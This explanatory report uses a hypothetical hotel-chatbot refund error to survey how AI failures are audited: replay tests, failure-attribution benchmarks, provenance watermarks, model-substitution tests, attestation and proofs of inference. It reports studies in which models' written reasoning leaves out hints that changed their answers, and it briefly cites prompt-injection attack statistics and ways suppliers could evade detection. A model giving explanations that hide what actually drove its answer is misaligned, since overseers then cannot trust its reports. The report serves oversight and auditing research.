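A complete trace would show that the guest's question scored 0.83, that the router picked the small model and version 3 of the short template, and that the reply promised a refund. It wouldn't show whether the template or the model caused the mistake. To find that out, someone has to run the request again many times with one component changed and count the wrong answers.

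### What happened and why

In their paper on auditable agents, Nian and colleagues point out that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. The small model received the code "NR" with the rest of its input. The log can't show whether the model ignored the code, misread it, or would have promised a refund whatever the booking record contained.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can separate a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript alone. In their own work with ActBench, a collection of attacks on AI agents, 84.9 percent of 9,199 successful attacks reached the agent through a response from an online service. However, 84.6 percent of the labelled tasks used that route, so the first figure alone doesn't show that services were the weak point. After they adjusted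 for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so services could have been safer than local files or much more dangerous.

A worse problem is that the hotel's logs cannot separate the template's effect from the model's. The router always pairs the small model with the short template and the large model with the full one. If nearly every wrong answer about refunds used the short template, nearly every one also came from the small model. Collecting more logs would not help, because the other combinations never occur in normal use.

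### Why an exact replay is difficult

A replay runs a recorded request again, either unchanged or with one element altered. Ideally, the unchanged request would reproduce the original reply word for word, so any difference after altering an element would be due to that alteration. This rarely works, for several reasons.

Sampling is the simplest component. The operator had set the temperature to 0.7, so the software chose each token partly at random. An auditor could set it to zero so that the software always chose the most probable token, but she would then be testing a different setting from the one used for the guest.

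Rerunning a model with the same prompt and the randomness set to zero doesn't guarantee the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes a test that sent an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

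The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but one of them can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the texts diverge from there. The guest's reply therefore depended slightly on how many other people were using the developer's servers at 14:02, which no field in the trace records. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change the output, and that the problem is worst in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can change the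 rest of a long chain of thought.

Thinking Machines solved the batching problem by fixing the order of the additions, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a separate test, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. An auditor can apply the same fix to an open model on her own hardware, but only the developer can apply it to a commercial model.

Documents change too. If the hotel's staff corrected the booking record after the complaint, a replay that fetched the new version would probably give the right answer and make it seem that the small model had not caused the error.

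A retired model is the hardest obstacle, because the hotel can't rerun a request on it, however complete its logs are. Anyone who replayed a request to DeepSeek's V4 Pro on 15 September 2026 would have received an answer from V4.1 Flash, under the old name. The developer may still have the old model's weights and could run the test itself. A customer who expects disputes could ask for a contract that keeps retired models available for audits, perhaps for a year or two.

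Agents are harder to replay because their surroundings have to be restored as well as their text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of 24 half-finished tasks, restored them, and continued each with a fixed script in place of a model. When a tool in the software failed at random 5 percent of the time, the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases. At a failure rate of 20 percent, they differed in 20 cases. Yet five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, so an auditor who compared only the copies would have trusted a faulty replay. The snapshots had left out the software's position in its sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers saved that too, every restored run matched the original. None of the differences had changed a task's final result, however.

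In the refund case, the auditor needs to reproduce only the chance of a wrong sentence, not the exact sentence. She can measure that chance by repeating the run many times.

### A replay test of the refund reply

Suppose the operator has kept the finished prompt, the settings and the dated model version, and the hotel has kept the booking record. The auditor runs each combination of model and template 100 times. The question, the booking record, the operator's line about short, friendly answers and the randomness setting of 0.7 stay the same. A reply counts as wrong if it tells the guest that he can get a full refund. Whoever marks the replies shouldn't know which combination produced them.

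The invented results are:

| Wrong answers in 100 runs | Full template | Short template |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 2 | 41 |
| Small model | 6 | 78 |

Between the best combination and the one the guest got, the number of wrong answers rises by 78 − 2 = 76. That rise has three parts:

- Changing only the template adds 41 − 2 = 39.
- Changing only the model adds 6 − 2 = 4.
- Changing both adds another 76 − 39 − 4 = 33, which is called the interaction.

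The full template states the exception for non-refundable bookings, and even the small model can usually follow a written exception. The short template's only clue is "NR", which the large model interprets correctly more often than not and the small model usually doesn't. The interaction arises because the full template and the large model each partly make up for the loss of the other, so replacing both does more damage than the separate changes suggest.

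The auditor may want to divide the 33 between the two. If she changes the template first, it accounts for 39 wrong answers and the model for the remaining 37. If she changes the model first, it accounts for 4 and the template for 72. The order is arbitrary, so she can average:

template: (39 + 72) / 2 = 55.5

model: (4 + 37) / 2 = 20.5

The two figures add up to 76. This average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint project among its members. With two components, it assigns half of the interaction to each.

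If a reply costs 1 cent from the small model and 10 cents from the large one, the test's 400 runs cost €22, far less than the €400 the guest lost.

### How certain are the numbers?

Another 100 runs of the same combination might give 74 or 83 wrong answers instead of 78. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, where p is the share of wrong answers and n the number of runs:

s = √(p(1 − p) / n)

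For the small model with the short template, s = √(0.78 × 0.22 / 100) ≈ 0.041, or about 4 wrong answers in 100. Quantities calculated from several cells are affected by the errors in each. The ranges below are rough 95 percent intervals, and very rough where the counts are as low as 2 and 6.

| Quantity | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Template alone | 39 | 29 to 49 |
| Model alone | 4 | −1 to 9 |
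| Interaction | 33 | 19 to 47 |
| Template, averaged over both orders | 55.5 | 49 to 62 |
| Model, averaged over both orders | 20.5 | 14 to 27 |

The template clearly matters, and so does its interaction with the model. But with the full template, the small model may be no worse than the large one. If the auditor ran each combination 1,000 times and the rates stayed the same, the range for the effect of changing only the model would shrink to about 2 to 6, which would show that the small model is worse.

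More runs can't correct a replay that tests the wrong system, for example because the developer has changed its own hidden instructions since 3 November. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would therefore require a measured comparison between the replay and the original, using an unedited request, before anyone interprets the results. The auditor should first decide how close the two error rates must be. She could then look for similar questions in the operator's log from that week. If 38 of 50 guests with non-refundable bookings got a wrong answer from the same model and template, the rate is 76 percent, which is close enough to the replay's 78 percent. If only 15 did, something is missing from the replay, and she should find it before drawing any conclusion from the table.

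### Why these are not shares of blame

The template's 55.5 is 73 percent of the total rise, but there are good reasons not to split the bill in the same proportion, with the hotel paying 73 percent and the model's developer 27 percent.

The figures depend on which components the auditor varies. If the operator hadn't lowered the router's threshold in October, the guest would have got the large model and the full template, with 2 wrong answers in 100. The operator's change therefore accounts for the whole rise of 76. Both calculations are correct, but the two-by-two test measures the effects of other components and leaves out the operator.

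Causes, unlike shares, can also overlap. With the full template, the small model would still have been wrong about 6 times in 100. At most 6 of its 78 wrong answers would therefore have happened anyway, so at least 72, or 92 percent, depended on the short template. By the same reasoning, at least 37 of the 78, or 47 percent, depended on the choice of the small model. The percentages add up to 139 because some wrong answers depended on both. A lawyer could be fairly confident that the guest would not have been misled "but for" the short template, but that wouldn't clear the operator.

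Blame also depends on what each company knew, promised and could have prevented, which a replay doesn't measure. A replay is still useful in a dispute because it stops the hotel from claiming that its template made no difference, and the operator from claiming that any model would have made the same mistake.

### Auditing the combination

Auditing the parts separately would have underestimated this failure. An auditor who tested the small model with a good template, and the short template with a good model, would have found increases of 4 and 39 wrong answers. Adding these to the baseline of 2, the auditor might have predicted 45 wrong answers, but the guest's combination of the small model and the short template produced 78.

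Neumann and Singh make the general argument for auditing what they call cascades, in which the effects of components build up as data passes from one to the next. They want auditors to test the interactions as well as the model. They think testing the finished product as a black box isn't enough, because it shows the result but not how it came about. They distinguish components that add information, change the model's behaviour, bring in details about the user, restrict the output, or alter its presentation. The hotel's assistant has most of these. Agents are harder to audit this way because they pick tools while they work, so the chain an auditor wants to test may not exist until somebody makes a request.

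The practical objection is the number of combinations. The refund reply had eight inputs besides chance. If each had one alternative, there would be 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and running each 100 times would take 25,600 calls. An auditor could instead test only the original, each single change and each pair of changes, which makes 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 combinations and 3,700 calls. She would miss failures that need three or more changes at once, but those are probably less common.

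Neumann and Singh's paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often cascades cause harm. It borrows a comparison between AI supply chains and a blended soup, whose ingredients can't be separated again. The comparison is too pessimistic for the hotel, where a fairly small test can separate the template's effect from the model's. It fits better where the companies won't share their components with each other, because then no one can run the test.

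### Software that searches for the faulty step

To run a replay test, an auditor must first choose which component or step to alter. The hotel's assistant has only a few components, but a team of agents may take hundreds of steps, and the auditor can't rerun all of them with alterations. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search for the faulty step, which they call failure attribution, usually by giving a language model the whole transcript and asking it where things went wrong.

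MAST, a taxonomy from 2025, lists 14 ways in which teams of agents fail. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) concludes from it that poor coordination and poor system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. That review counts more than 1,600 traces behind the taxonomy, while Pakhomov and Nijkamp count 150; the larger figure apparently includes traces that people or software labelled afterwards. The taxonomy gives auditors useful terms for describing failures, but labelling a failure doesn't identify its cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that MAST's verification failures, in which nobody properly checks the work, are also common in successful runs.

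Who&When, the other project, is a benchmark of 184 failed runs. The task is to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method introduced with the benchmark identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases, but the right step in only 14.2 percent.

Results have improved a good deal since then. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) looks at the points where one agent uses information from another. In one example, a program correctly identifies Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of American presidents that lie farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeat the error. BLADE estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, checks whether the decision used them correctly, and gives these findings to a model that picks the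 decisive step from the whole transcript. The paper tests the method on 1,228 failed runs without giving it the correct answers to the tasks.

| Test set | How the errors arose | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-crafted systems | Naturally | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, generated systems | Naturally | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Researchers injected them | 84.0% | 80.9% |
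| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Researchers injected them | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Researchers injected them | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Average | | 66.8% | 57.6% |

The method's average accuracy in identifying the right step is 5.6 points higher than that of the next best method, which shows a model the whole transcript and asks it for the step. The gain comes from checking how agents used their information, which added 2.4 to 3.4 points in four of the test sets to what the map of dependencies achieved alone. The whole experiment cost about $1.90 in model fees, so price is no reason to avoid such tools.

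Finding the step that caused a failure is harder in long transcripts. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses Who&When and LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. Its method starts from the final result and follows handoffs between agents backwards, so the model reads only the connected steps in detail. In four tests with two models, it located the exact step more often than any of ten competing methods. It led the runner-up by only 1.84 to 3.26 percent, but it used 66 to 90 percent fewer tokens. The lower token use is its main advantage, because it could let an auditor run the method on every failure.

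### Clues that give the answer away

BLADE's score of 80.9 percent comes from *Who&When Pro*, a set of 12,326 failed runs from 2026. *Who&When Pro* replays the successful beginning of a run exactly and then injects an error, so the location of the fault is certain. This improves on asking people to guess, but an injected error may look different from a natural one.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier that reads each step of a transcript separately. It can't detect that an agent is about to place a book it hasn't yet found, because the evidence is in a different step. Yet it found the faulty step in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, and in 95.2 percent of 3,276 runs of another system. GPT-4.1, a much more capable model, found only 58.8 percent of the ALFAgent errors.

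An even simpler clue was that the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of the 311 ALFAgent runs, a side effect of how the creators injected errors. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's answers scored at least 99.7 percent. When the researchers added harmless reasoning after the error, those models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. Models without that training lost at most 9 points, so they had evidently been relying on the content.

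BLADE's developers found a similar leak in Magentic-One's runs, where an internal ledger exposed the injected step in 636 of 811 cases. They removed the ledger before testing, but other clues may remain. Xu and Gao report that a step's position alone is a strong clue in most of the systems they examined.

For an audit, the hand-crafted set in Who&When is probably the best guide. It also comes from Magentic-One, but its failures arose naturally, and BLADE's accuracy there is 31.0 percent instead of 80.9 percent. Length accounts for some of the gap. The hand-crafted runs average 51.6 steps, and even among the injected errors, BLADE's accuracy fell to 56.1 percent when the agents took more than seven steps. Still, BLADE picks the wrong step in about two out of three of the hand-crafted runs, which is too often to rely on it when deciding who pays.

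Sometimes there may be no single step to identify as the cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 289 cases in which experts could record several plausible attributions instead of one. The refund reply is a similar case, since a reasonable expert could attribute it to either the router's choice or the model's answer.

Most of these tools define the decisive step by what would have happened after a correction, but, like a person reading the records, they don't make the correction and rerun the system. Some newer methods do. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe several, but found none that reported how closely its replays matched the original runs. An auditor would do best to let the software suggest a few suspicious steps and then replay those.

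### The model's own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the guest's trace contains no reasoning because the small model's reasoning mode was off. If the model had written "The policy allows a refund up to 48 hours before arrival, and he arrives next week", an auditor would naturally conclude that it had relied on the short template.

An agent's written reasoning is a useful clue to the source of an error. When it was removed from the ALFAgent transcripts, the scores of the three untrained models in Xu and Gao's test fell by 42 to 46 points. But those errors were produced by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at the faulty step, so the reasoning there may have been unusually revealing.

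A model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, but their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but an auditor has to test for influence as these experiments did, by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes.

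Models may also be poor critics of their own reasoning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, who took wrong claims in mathematics and logic problems and changed only the label giving each claim's source. The models openly corrected the same claims 23 to 93 points more often when the label attributed them to a user, a tool or a memory than when it attributed them to the model's own thoughts. The absence of doubt in a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning was sound. Unlike the earlier comparison of system prompts and user messages, this experiment kept the wording identical, and it still found a large effect of position.

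An explanation requested afterwards is even weaker evidence. If the hotel asked its chatbot why it had promised a refund, the software would start a new call, perhaps to a different model with different instructions. That model would produce a plausible account from the transcript, as any other reader could. Reasoning that the original model wrote before its answer is worth keeping, but the auditor should treat it as a suggestion about which component to change in the replay.

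### When the logs are missing

Sometimes the output text is the only record left. For example, an employee may copy a report written by several agents into an email, and the system may delete its logs before someone finds a harmful claim in the report a month later.

Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a way to prepare for this, called implicit execution tracing. (Yi Nian also led the paper on auditable agents.) Each agent gets a secret key. While the agent writes, its software slightly raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others, in a pattern that depends on the key and the preceding words. Readers notice nothing. An auditor with a register of all the keys can later measure how well each stretch of text fits each agent's pattern. For agent a, the score at position t is the average over the next w tokens:

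f(t, a) = (x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + … + x_{t+w−1}(a)) / w

x_j(a) measures how well token j fits the key of agent a. The agent with the highest score over a stretch of text probably wrote it, and the software searches for the points where the highest-scoring agent changes.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8 and 86.7 percent of tokens to the right agent. Two language models using only style and content assigned between 19 and 32 percent correctly. In a 1,000-token report, the method would assign roughly 130 to 180 tokens to the wrong agent, so an auditor should be careful with a single disputed sentence near a boundary between agents' text. On two sets of mathematics problems, the marking had no significant effect on the accuracy of the answers.

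Finding out who wrote a passage is much easier than finding out who caused a failure. The researchers also removed the agents' names from Who&When transcripts, used the keys to restore them, and then asked a model which agent was at fault:

| Procedure for finding the agent at fault | Names intact | Names removed, no keys | Names removed, restored with keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole transcript at once | 54.2% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
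| Read it step by step | 33.1% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Keep halving the transcript | 42.7% | 0% | 22.0% |

When the agents' names are removed from a transcript, identifying the responsible agent is nearly impossible without keys. With keys, the procedure recovers between 45 and 65 percent of its accuracy on intact transcripts, but it still identifies the wrong agent in more than three out of four cases. An ordinary log that includes the agents' names would be far better evidence.

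The method requires every agent to use its key while writing and someone trustworthy to hold the register, so it doesn't work on text that unmarked agents have already produced. It also assumes that the agents' operators cooperate, and doesn't cover a company that wants to hide its part or imitate another company's pattern. Heavy rewriting gradually destroys the signal.

For the refund reply, a key could at best confirm that the small model generated the sentence, if a sentence that short contained enough signal. The short template and the router produced none of the words the guest read, so the text would carry no mark of their part in the mistake.

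## Can an outsider check which model and instructions were used?

The simplest evidence is the model name that many APIs return with each answer. A Codex user learned from this name that GPT-5.2 had answered him. But the supplier's software writes the name, so a supplier that wants to hide a substitution can falsify it.

Some suppliers apparently serve a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it, and directly audited 24 of their endpoints (the addresses where customers send requests). *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports that about 45.8 percent of those endpoints failed the identity check, and that one sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

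An outsider learns little by asking a model to identify itself. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that open models could name their family and developer, but gave correct details of their size or numerical precision less than 5 percent of the time. Even the family names they gave became unreliable when the system prompt identified them as Llama.

### Comparing an API with a reference model

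An auditor can instead compare the API's answers with those of a copy she trusts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. Its null hypothesis is that the API and the trusted copy give each possible answer y to a prompt x with the same probability:

H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

P describes the trusted copy and Q describes the API. The auditor rejects the hypothesis that P and Q are the same if the answers differ by more than chance would explain.

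The main experiments used 25 prompts, each with a Wikipedia passage for the model to continue. The researchers collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, or 250 per source, and limited each answer to 50 tokens.

To measure distance, they counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt had the same token. Leaving out a scaling step, the distance is

d = a(P, P) + a(Q, Q) − 2 × a(P, Q)

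where a is the average number of matching positions. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 20 positions on average, and so do two from the API, but an answer from one matches an answer from the other at only 14. Then d = 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. To find out whether 12 is unusually large, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups 1,000 times and recalculate d each time. If only eight shuffles produce a distance of 12 or more, the p-value is about 0.008, and she rejects the hypothesis.

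The researchers set the false-positive rate at 5 percent, so about one honest API in 20 would fail. The test's median power was 77.4 percent, meaning it typically missed nearly a quarter of altered models. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models at a stricter significance level of 1 percent and flagged 11, far more than chance alone would produce. The most expensive single audit cost $0.93. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the team states in the paper that it shared nothing with any provider before publication.

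A failed test shows that the answers differ, but it doesn't prove fraud, because a faulty setting can cause the difference as easily as a cheaper model can.

### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Newer tests rely on differences in how language models make random choices. A model asked for a random number picks some numbers more often than others, and the most common picks differ between models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, had 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, choose from short lists of items such as letters, numbers and colours. An audit asks five such questions 50 times each. For the four models examined closely, more than 99.5 percent of the audit's decisions were correct. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, after a one-time cost of up to $0.96 to collect reference answers.

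*KBF* (2026) tests for model substitution by asking questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where models differ in what they get right. The test detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a supplier money, and rejected none of the 16 controls in which the supplier used the model it claimed.

The hotel could run a test like this on the platform operator by buying the same small model directly from the developer as a reference. It couldn't check the developer this way, because a secret change to the model might affect the reference too. Its best option would be to compare today's answers with ones it had saved months ago, which could reveal a change but not the reason for it.

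### Occasional rerouting

A supplier is harder to catch if it substitutes a cheaper model only some of the time. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a full-precision model with answers from a lower-precision copy. When the copy supplied 20 percent of the answers, Gao's test detected the mixture only about 5 percent of the time, no better than its false-positive rate.

Zhang and colleagues explain how many requests an auditor needs. Suppose a supplier diverts a share ε of requests, and a share q of the substitute's answers are ones that the real model would practically never give. The auditor needs about

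m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

requests to reduce her chance of missing the diversion to δ. With q at 0.5 and δ at 0.05, she needs 60 requests to detect a 10 percent diversion and about 600 to detect 1 percent. If the two models' answers overlap heavily, the number grows with 1/ε² instead, so a diversion one tenth as common takes 100 times as many requests.

In experiments with commercial models, Zhang and colleagues used 80 requests and detected a 30 percent diversion 85 percent of the time, with a false-positive rate of 1.7 percent. These figures cover 218 of 272 pairs of models. The other 54 pairs were too similar, often because both models came from the same family, as the hotel's large and small models probably do.

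The calculation also assumes that the supplier diverts requests at random, but a router is designed to choose a model based on the request. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) allows for routing that depends on the prompt, and recommends test prompts that look like ordinary traffic. The hotel's router would probably class "choose a colour" as easy every time and send it to the small model. An auditor who used only such questions would correctly identify the small model but learn nothing about which refund questions reach the large one. A dishonest supplier could also recognise the test questions and use the advertised model only for those.

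### Reduced precision and hidden prompts

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer digits, which saves memory and money. Most of the model's behaviour stays the same, so a test has less to detect. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell four models' answers from those of their quantised copies, and accuracy stayed near 50 percent, the same as guessing. Log-probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each token was, are a stronger signal, but many suppliers don't return them, and the auditor needs the original weights for comparison.

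More sensitive tests also detect harmless differences. Zhang and colleagues compared companies that served the same open model, could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs, and attribute this to differences in quantisation and low-level software. A buyer who had paid for full precision would care about the quantisation, but probably not about the low-level software.

Hidden prompts can make an honest supplier look dishonest. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept five models unchanged and varied only the system prompt. Gao's test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of 15 trials, and for three of the five models, a system prompt containing only a single space was enough to cause this error. In the refund case, the operator's instruction about short, friendly answers might make the operator fail a test for the small model even though it had used that model.

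AgentProv avoids most of this by examining which tool a model chooses when several would do the job, such as three different calendar programs. The choice depends less on the surrounding wording, and only one of the 15 trials gave a false alarm. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, using 1,000 requests that would typically cost less than $1. It missed substitution once the real model answered about half of the requests, or 40 percent for one pair.

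In the hotel's case, a test that ignores the system prompt would confirm that the small model had answered, but wouldn't detect the missing sentence about non-refundable bookings. Miao and colleagues' test often fails a model when its prompt has changed, but can't distinguish this from a changed model. For instance, GPT-6 Sol failed every time it was asked to prefer the last option.

Token counts can give a clue more specific to prompts. If the hotel sends 180 tokens and the API reports 205, something has probably added 25. Wang and colleagues used such counts to scan 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, and found that 44 percent deviated from the models' official format. Not all of these endpoints had hidden prompts, and a token count doesn't reveal the added text.

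*Don't Change My View* (2025) describes Prompt Detective, a method for testing whether a service uses a prompt the auditor already has. The auditor collects answers from the service and from the same model with the known prompt, converts them into vectors, and compares the averages. She then uses a shuffling test like Gao's to determine whether the difference is too large to be due to chance. If the hotel knew which model had answered, it could use this method to check whether its long template was in use. Finding no difference wouldn't prove that the prompts were identical.

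### How attestation works

The tests above need no cooperation from the supplier, but they give only statistical evidence about a service as a whole. Attestation, a signed statement backed by hardware, can provide evidence about a particular reply. 商傳媒 reports that industry and legal experts have called for every response to include one that gives the model's identifier, its numerical precision, and hashes of its weights and the system prompt.

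The hardware is a trusted execution environment, a protected region of a processor whose contents even the machine's operating system can't read or change. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a procedure that would work as follows if the operator ran its router in such a region:

1. An auditor reviews the router's software and publishes the hash of the approved version.
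2. When the operator starts the router, the hardware hashes the software and configuration that it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The hotel's software sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the nonce. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the signing key.
5. The hotel's software checks the signature, the nonce and the measurement. If any is wrong, it refuses to send the guest's question.

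The nonce stops the operator from presenting an old report. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) applies attestation to routers and also ties the report to the encrypted connection. Otherwise the operator could show the hotel a report from an approved router and send the question to a different one.

The developer would have to do the same for the small model, measuring its weights as well as the software. An attested router can prove what it sent to the developer, but not what the developer did with it.

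Protection slows the model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100 processor with and without it. With 64 requests at once, protection reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or 2.9 percent. With one request at a time, it reduced output by 15.4 percent.

Attestation relies on the chip maker's keys and on the hardware resisting attack. It also ties customers to particular processors and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026). The auditor also needs a trustworthy hash to compare against, which can be hard to get. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a study of quantised open models, finds that parties who independently convert the same original weights may get slightly different files, and so different hashes. If an auditor has to allow for these differences, someone could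 alter 0.02 to 0.2 percent of the weights without detection. A compiler setting removed the differences on the tested machines, but it wasn't the default in September 2026.

### Checking a prompt without reading it

The operator can commit to its prompts even if it regards them as trade secrets. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a signed statement that links the model's hash, the hashes of the private inputs, the system prompt and the output. A hash can still reveal a prompt that someone can guess, although the paper asserts that hashes of private values reveal nothing about the text. For example, an employee who had seen versions 2 and 3 of the short template could hash both and see which one matched.

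Adding a secret random number prevents this:

c = H(r ‖ p)

Here p is the prompt, r is the random number, H is the hash function and c is the value in the signed statement. The hotel can store c without learning anything useful about p. If the guest complains, the operator gives p and r to an auditor, who recomputes c. The operator can't substitute a better prompt at that point, because that prompt would produce a different value.

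If the operator uses the same random number r for as long as a template stays unchanged, the hotel can also see when the template changes. If c is the same through 8 September and different on 9 September, the hotel knows that someone changed the template or r, and it can ask which. The hotel would see a change like the one to Grok's prompt the same night, but it would not see what the change was.

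The measured software must hash the template separately from the finished prompt, because each guest's name and dates make every finished prompt different. It must also compute both hashes itself from the text it uses. If the operator could supply the hashes, it could send version 3 of the template to the model and report the hash of version 2.

### Recomputation by a second party

A second party can also check a reply by running the model again. The same model may produce slightly different numbers on different machines, so the checker has to allow for small differences without accepting a reply from a different model.

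In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the supplier saves a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations. A checker repeats the calculations and compares fingerprints, which can expose a change of model, prompt or precision. *DiFR* (2025) also compares a service with a reference implementation, and studies whether a checker can tell from batches of only 32 tokens that a supplier has stored part of the model's working memory at 8-bit precision.

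Recomputation takes roughly one more run of the model, though a model usually processes a finished answer faster than it generates one. Access is the bigger obstacle, because the checker needs the weights, the full prompt and often the random seed. This is practical for open models, but the hotel will never get the weights of a commercial one, so it would have to rely on an auditor to whom the developer gives access.

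The supplier doesn't need to let anyone check every reply. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the supplier first publishes a hash of its model, then logs about 1 kilobyte per token. An auditor who looks like an ordinary customer requests proof only after receiving the answer, when it is too late for the supplier to switch to the right model. If the supplier had diverted 10 percent of requests at random, 30 such checks would catch it with a probability of

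1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

provided that each check reliably recognises a substituted answer.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can replace the trusted checker. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, and later produces a proof that a reply came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof, and a zero-knowledge proof doesn't reveal the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve. It lists the risk that a routing service could secretly substitute another model as one reason to want such proofs.

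Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. *Maverick* (2026) reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove a single token after a 1,024-token prompt, and about 21 seconds to verify it. A hotel could not make its guests wait that long for a reply, but if proving the small model's one-cent reply cost 95 cents, the expense would be reasonable in a dispute about €400.

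Proofs of inference are getting faster to produce. An older system, zkLLM, needed 388.3 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Sable* (2026) reports proving times 40 to 64 times shorter than zkLLM's per parameter and token, partly because of better hardware. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so they suit auditors of open models better than companies with secret weights.

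Methods that need much less computation check only part of the calculation or offer weaker guarantees. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds and verifies a sampled path in about 12 milliseconds, but each proof is 3.4 megabytes. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that proving adds 0.97 percent to the running time of a 13-billion-parameter model and verifying adds 0.12 percent.

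Song's design also uses sampling, and it covers the hidden prompt and the precision at which the model actually runs. He criticises FlashProve for proving a whole-number version of the model, which can diverge from the one customers use. However, under his default settings, a reply would pass even if the supplier had skipped just under half of the calculation. Reducing that tolerance from almost half to a tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and make the proof about 6.6 times as much work. Even at an easier setting, his prototype took 450 seconds to prove a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

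### What each method can establish

The table assumes that the auditor carries out each method well.

| Method | Model | Precision | Prompt | Routing rule | Who must cooperate | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the response | The supplier's claim | Seldom included | No | No | Supplier | Supplier |
| Statistical test | Strong evidence of a complete swap | Sometimes | May detect a change, or test for a known prompt | At best, the share of requests diverted | Nobody, if a reference is available | The reference, and that the supplier treats test questions normally |
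| Attestation | Yes, if the hardware or measured software hashes the weights | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, if measured software hashes it | Yes, if the router and its settings are measured | Operator and developer | Chip maker, measured software and the auditor who reviewed it |
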